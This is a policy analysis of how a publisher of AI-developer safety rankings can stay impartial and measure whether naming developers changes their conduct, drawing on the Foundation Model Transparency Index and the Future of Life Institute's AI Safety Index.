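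The reviewer should serve a fixed term that ministers can't cut short over an unwelcome verdict. The publisher should log every contact from politicians and developers about a pending verdict and release the log with the result. Competitors can try to influence verdicts too. The AI Act lets companies that build on another developer's model complain to the Commission's AI Office, and a well-supported complaint can lead to a formal inquiry. A safety body should treat such a complaint as a lead and keep it off the list until its own assessors have checked it.

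Procedural checks don't help if the term itself is biased. A requirement that models give "politically balanced" answers could pass every check and still let officials punish developers for answers they dislike. Before adopting a term, the publisher should consult on the wording and test it on past releases from every developer. If only one developer fails, it may have a real weakness, or someone may have written the term to target it. Before naming any developer, the publisher should explain publicly what harm the term prevents and have people outside the government check that explanation.

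## Judging whether naming has changed AI developers' conduct

A publisher can keep a fair and accurate list for years without changing what any developer does. To claim an effect, it has to show that developers changed their conduct and would not have done so without the list.

### What would count as an effect

Suppose a list records whether each developer gives outside testers at least two weeks with a new model before its release. A developer that used to give testers three days writes a two-week minimum into its safety framework. So far only its written policy has changed, but if testers then get 15 days with the next model, its conduct has changed too. If a new law was about to require two weeks anyway, the list at most made the change happen sooner.

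A list can also affect conduct by preventing a change. A developer might want to cut testing from three days to one to keep up with a rival, but decide against it because the list would expose the cut. A simple before-and-after comparison would miss this effect.

### What to measure before the list appears

The publisher should take its first measurements before it announces the list, because developers may react to the announcement, as Slovenia's tax debtors did. For each developer's last few releases, it could record when outside testers and customers each got access, and which safeguards withstood attacks by the publisher's own assessors. It should also save copies of each developer's promises, since companies revise their web pages and withdraw old models.

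An evaluation should also measure some practices that the list won't cover. If those improve as much as the listed ones, something other than the list, such as a new law, is probably responsible. If they get worse, the developer may have moved staff from unlisted work to listed work.

When a publisher changes its terms, it should score the same evidence under both the old and new terms that year. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a lower score means worse conduct or a harder test.

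### Comparing so few developers

The ideal comparison is between developers on the list and similar developers that aren't. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) recounts two audits of face-recognition software that came close to this. In 2017, researchers tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. A year later, a second audit found that all three companies had reduced those differences considerably. It also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not, and found differences about as large as those of the other three in 2017. This is good evidence that naming companies changed their products, although Amazon and Kairos may have lagged for other reasons.

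Comparing named developers with unnamed ones gives weak evidence when there are only a handful of companies. If a publisher named two of five developers at random, those two would improve the most one time in ten even if naming had no effect, because there are ten ways to choose two developers from five.

A publisher can learn more from five developers by comparing terms rather than developers. If it measures all five on 12 terms but publishes the verdicts on only six, chosen at random, it will have 30 published verdicts to compare with 30 unpublished ones.

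| Terms | Passes before publication | Passes a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six published terms | 12 of 30 | 21 of 30 | +9 |
| Six unpublished terms | 12 of 30 | 17 of 30 | +5 |

In this invented result, developers improved on five verdicts without any publicity, so the publisher can credit the list with about four of the nine improvements on the published terms. One developer could account for all four, so the publisher should also report each developer's results separately. The estimate will be too low if publicity makes developers more careful about everything, and too high if they neglect the unpublished terms to work on the published ones. A publisher shouldn't withhold news of a failure that endangers people, so this design suits only terms whose results can safely go unpublished for a year.

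Interviews can help explain the numbers. Bommasani and colleagues describe a study of the 2018 Ranking Digital Rights index, which ranked 26 technology companies on privacy and freedom of expression. The researcher read the index's internal documents, interviewed representatives of 11 of the companies and 14 civil society groups, among others, and concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies. But the companies that agree to interviews may be those that cared most about their ranking. A dated memo that gives the list as a reason for a decision would be stronger evidence than an employee's recollection.

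### Why transparency scores rose in 2024

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, has the longest record of scoring AI developers. It awards one point for each of 100 items of information that a developer discloses, such as details of its training data, risk tests or how people use its model. It measures openness, so a developer can score well while describing poor safety practices.

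The index scored 10 developers in October 2023, with an average of 37, and 14 developers in May 2024, with an average of 58. The 100 indicators and the standard for earning each point stayed the same. But the researchers had searched for public information themselves in 2023, whereas in 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information.

On average, developers newly disclosed information on 16.6 indicators during the second round, which earned them 14.2 points. Without those points, the average score would have been about 44. Most of the rise therefore came from disclosures companies made while taking part, many of which would probably not have appeared without the index.

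The effect on disclosure is real, but it may have come from the request for a report rather than from the publicity of 2023. The eight developers from the first edition gained 19 points on average, but the six newcomers averaged 57.5, only a point less than those eight. If the publicity had caused the improvement, the newcomers should have lagged behind, as Amazon and Kairos did. The comparison isn't conclusive, because developers that published their models' weights tended to score higher, and they made up three of the six newcomers but only three of the other eight. The newcomers could also have learned from the first edition.

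There is much less evidence of a change in conduct. OpenAI's score rose by one point, and its only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-generated content because the tool was inaccurate. Scores on the treatment of data workers rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more companies said they used no outside workers. That information is useful, but it doesn't mean that any worker got better pay.

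Some developers told the researchers that they took part because customers had asked about transparency. This suggests that buyers' interest can at least get developers to answer questions for a list.

### Why they fell in 2025

The average then dropped 17 points to 41. Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs the index, sums this up as "Companies score worse this year" (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). The drop exaggerates how much companies changed. The following comparison uses the scores for individual companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) and the changes between editions.

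| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Average of these nine | Not available | 55 | 49 |
| Average of all developers scored | 37 | 58 | 41 |

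The average score of the nine developers in both of the last two editions fell by only about six points. Most of the rest of the overall decline came from changes in which companies the index covered. The five developers that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22.

Even the six-point fall is hard to interpret, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers added 55 new ones and adapted the other 36, deliberately making some of them harder to meet. For example, a developer could previously earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

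Whether a company wrote its own report also affected its score. Only seven companies submitted reports in 2025, down from 14 the year before, so the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Those six averaged 25, while the seven that wrote their own averaged 54. The gap was much narrower on six indicators based on information anyone can look up, such as a model's terms of use. On those, the seven averaged 4.6 points out of six and the others averaged 3.5. The companies that didn't write reports were therefore probably less open, but by less than the gap in total scores would imply.

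Companies could correct or add to the evidence after receiving their draft scores, which raised the average score by 9.7 points. This gain was larger than the whole fall in scores among the nine repeat developers. A company could therefore lose several points just by spending less time on the researchers' emails.

The nine unchanged indicators provide better evidence that some companies became less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta had disclosed the type and number of chips it used, but for its newer model it gave only the type. Anyone could download Mistral's flagship model in 2024, but not its flagship in 2025. Mistral's decision changed its conduct as well as its disclosure, though the change isn't necessarily bad for safety.

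IBM and Writer improved substantially even though the test had become harder. Both sell mainly to other businesses. The four developers that do so averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers give developers more reason to be open, because a company that builds on a model takes on some of its risks. This fits what developers said about their customers in 2024, but IBM might have published the same information for its business customers without an index.

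Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a particularly low ranking but have little incentive to reach the top. If so, a list could raise the worst scores without producing many excellent ones. Meta's score fell 29 points, leaving it only 17 points above the bottom, which casts some doubt on even this limited effect.

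### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to judging conduct. Its fourth edition, from July, grades nine companies using 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and preparation for extreme risks. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence the institute had gathered up to 3 June. Each graded some or all of the areas, and the institute averaged their grades.

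| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | July score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

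Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, four received a lower grade, one received a higher grade and three stayed the same. Some of these changes may mean very little. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. Assuming four reviewers graded each area, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if two of them had marked it one step higher in a single area. Meta earned its D+ by the same margin. The drops for xAI and DeepSeek are larger. If the winter edition used the same grade boundaries, xAI lost at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek at least 0.53.

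The institute kept 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two, on major safety incidents and military use of AI. Several companies could have lost marks on the new indicators for things they were already doing in the winter. The grades would be easier to compare over time if the institute also published July grades without them.

The five companies that answered the institute's survey also took the top five places. More careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gave the reviewers more evidence and is itself one of the 37 indicators. This was the first time xAI didn't reply, so some of its fall may be due to that rather than to worse practice. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor safety work, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true.

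Some readers will distrust the panel. One reviewer, David Krueger, calls companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous", according to the Future of Life Institute. Another reviewer founded Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. A reader who opposes such a ban would be unlikely to fault a company for not endorsing the call. The institute says panelists' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments", but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much any one reviewer affected the result.

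A strict panel is less of a problem for measuring change than for measuring safety, because a reviewer who is equally strict every time lowers both the old and new grades. But the comparison is reliable only if the panel stays the same, and one member was new in July. The institute could publish each reviewer's grades without the reviewer's name, so that readers could compare the grades from those who served on both panels.

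Developers that publish their models' weights may also object to how they are scored. One indicator covers whether a company prevents people from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is very hard once anyone can download the model. The Transparency Index gives a point for publishing the weights. Publishing them could therefore move a company such as Mistral, which has released some models this way, up one list and down the other. Either treatment is defensible, but a list's publisher should explain which risk or benefit it is scoring.

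### The retreat from promises to pause

The July edition also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

These are the four highest-ranked companies, and all four answered the survey. Companies can therefore cooperate with a list and outscore their competitors on it while withdrawing one of the most important promises. Anthropic still received a B- for its safety framework, the best grade in that area.

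Lists can affect how companies work internally. Wan and colleagues report that some developers set up internal processes to prepare their reports for the 2024 Transparency Index. But a team that compiles answers for researchers usually has no say over whether the company would delay a valuable model.

Nobody can now test whether the four companies would have retreated further without the index, because it covered every leading American developer and left none for comparison. But the institute has given each company specific recommendations, such as telling Anthropic to restore its commitment to pause. In the next edition, the institute could report how many of these each company followed, alongside the company's progress on practices that the institute did not mention.

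### What happened after the Seoul grades

The 16 companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024 had until 10 February 2025 to publish their policies on severe risks. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) announced grades for all 16. Ten had not publicly met every part of the promise, and six got an F. Anthropic's B- was the highest grade.

The announcement named Meta, xAI and Mistral among the ten. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta and xAI had published fuller safety frameworks by July 2026. The institute still wanted Meta to make its thresholds measurable and set up a way to audit its framework. It found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. It was still asking Mistral to publish a full framework.

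By November 2025 the number of signatories had grown to 20, but eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The other 12 had published one, the same number that Stelling and colleagues assessed the next month.

The Midas Project's count of ten covers companies that had missed any part of the promise, while the later count of eight covers only those with no framework. A company with a vague framework, like many of those that Stelling and colleagues assessed, could appear in the first count and not the second, so the two counts do not show that fewer companies broke the promise.

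The documents companies publish have still changed a lot. *ai safety policies*, an early ranking by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, found that of the companies it assessed, only Anthropic had released a policy of this kind. But the ranking and the Midas Project's grades can explain only part of the change, because the companies had also promised two governments to publish by a fixed deadline. Some published their policies in the week of the deadline, before the Midas Project announced its results.

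### Laws and lawsuits as other causes

New laws make it harder to tell whether naming developers caused their recent improvements. California's requirement to publish a safety framework was already in force when the July index appeared, and New York's was due to take effect six months later. The Future of Life Institute itself links the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching deadlines in the United States and the EU.

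The law also seems to explain which companies have fuller frameworks better than publicity does. The index graded all nine companies in public, but the five with fuller frameworks all belong to American groups. The institute was still asking the other four, three Chinese companies and France's Mistral, to publish a full framework. The law doesn't completely explain the difference, since the EU's rules apply to Mistral too.

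The next Transparency Index will have the same difficulty. Its researchers matched their questions about training data to the summary that the EU requires, and they expect the legal duty to raise scores. Comparing scores on those questions with scores on topics the EU's template doesn't cover would help identify the cause. One such topic is the cost of building the model, which only IBM and Writer disclosed in 2025. If scores rise only on training data, the law is the more likely cause, but customers or the index may have had some influence if companies also become more open about costs.

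Outside pressures can hide a list's effect, as well as produce changes that look like it. Companies facing copyright lawsuits have good reason to say less about their training data. Scores for giving outsiders access to that data fell from 20% to 7% between the index's first two editions, while the overall average rose. The index may have encouraged openness while lawyers were advising against it.

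### Signs that a list is failing

**Scores can rise without a change in conduct.** IBM scored 95 in 2025 after writing almost all its answers in the format of the Transparency Index's sample answers. Following the samples was sensible and probably made the answers clearer, but developers can also get better at filling in a form without doing anything else differently. Each year, a publisher should choose some passages from developers' answers at random and check them against what happened, for instance by asking the outside testers how long they had with a model. It can also compare results on published tests with results on similar secret ones. If developers pass 90% of the published tests but only 60% of the secret ones, they are probably preparing for the published tests.

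A list can look successful because developers stop taking part. Seven companies that the Transparency Index contacted in 2025 declined, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, and two more did not respond. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer. Another argued that this kind of transparency was wrong for companies that serve businesses, although such companies took the top three places. If five developers score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the two lowest leave, the average rises from 40 to 50 although no developer has improved. A publisher should keep assessing absent developers from public evidence, and should report the change in scores among the developers it has scored every time.

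To catch developers weakening their promises, as happened with pausing, the publisher should have assessors compare each new version of a promise with the saved one. The assessors should mark each change as stronger, weaker or neutral without knowing which developer wrote the promise. If most changes are marked weaker after two editions of the list, publishing it may be leading developers to promise less.

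To learn whether anyone uses its verdicts, the publisher should count contracts that refer to its terms, insurers that ask about them and regulators that open cases because of a verdict. Press coverage is a poor measure of use. The Future of Life Institute lists coverage of earlier editions of its AI Safety Index in the New York Times, the Financial Times and many other outlets, but an article doesn't show that anyone switched suppliers. The publisher should decide in advance how much use would justify the cost of the list. If no buyer, insurer or regulator has acted on a verdict after two years, the publisher should ask them what information they would act on, and close the list if it can't provide that.
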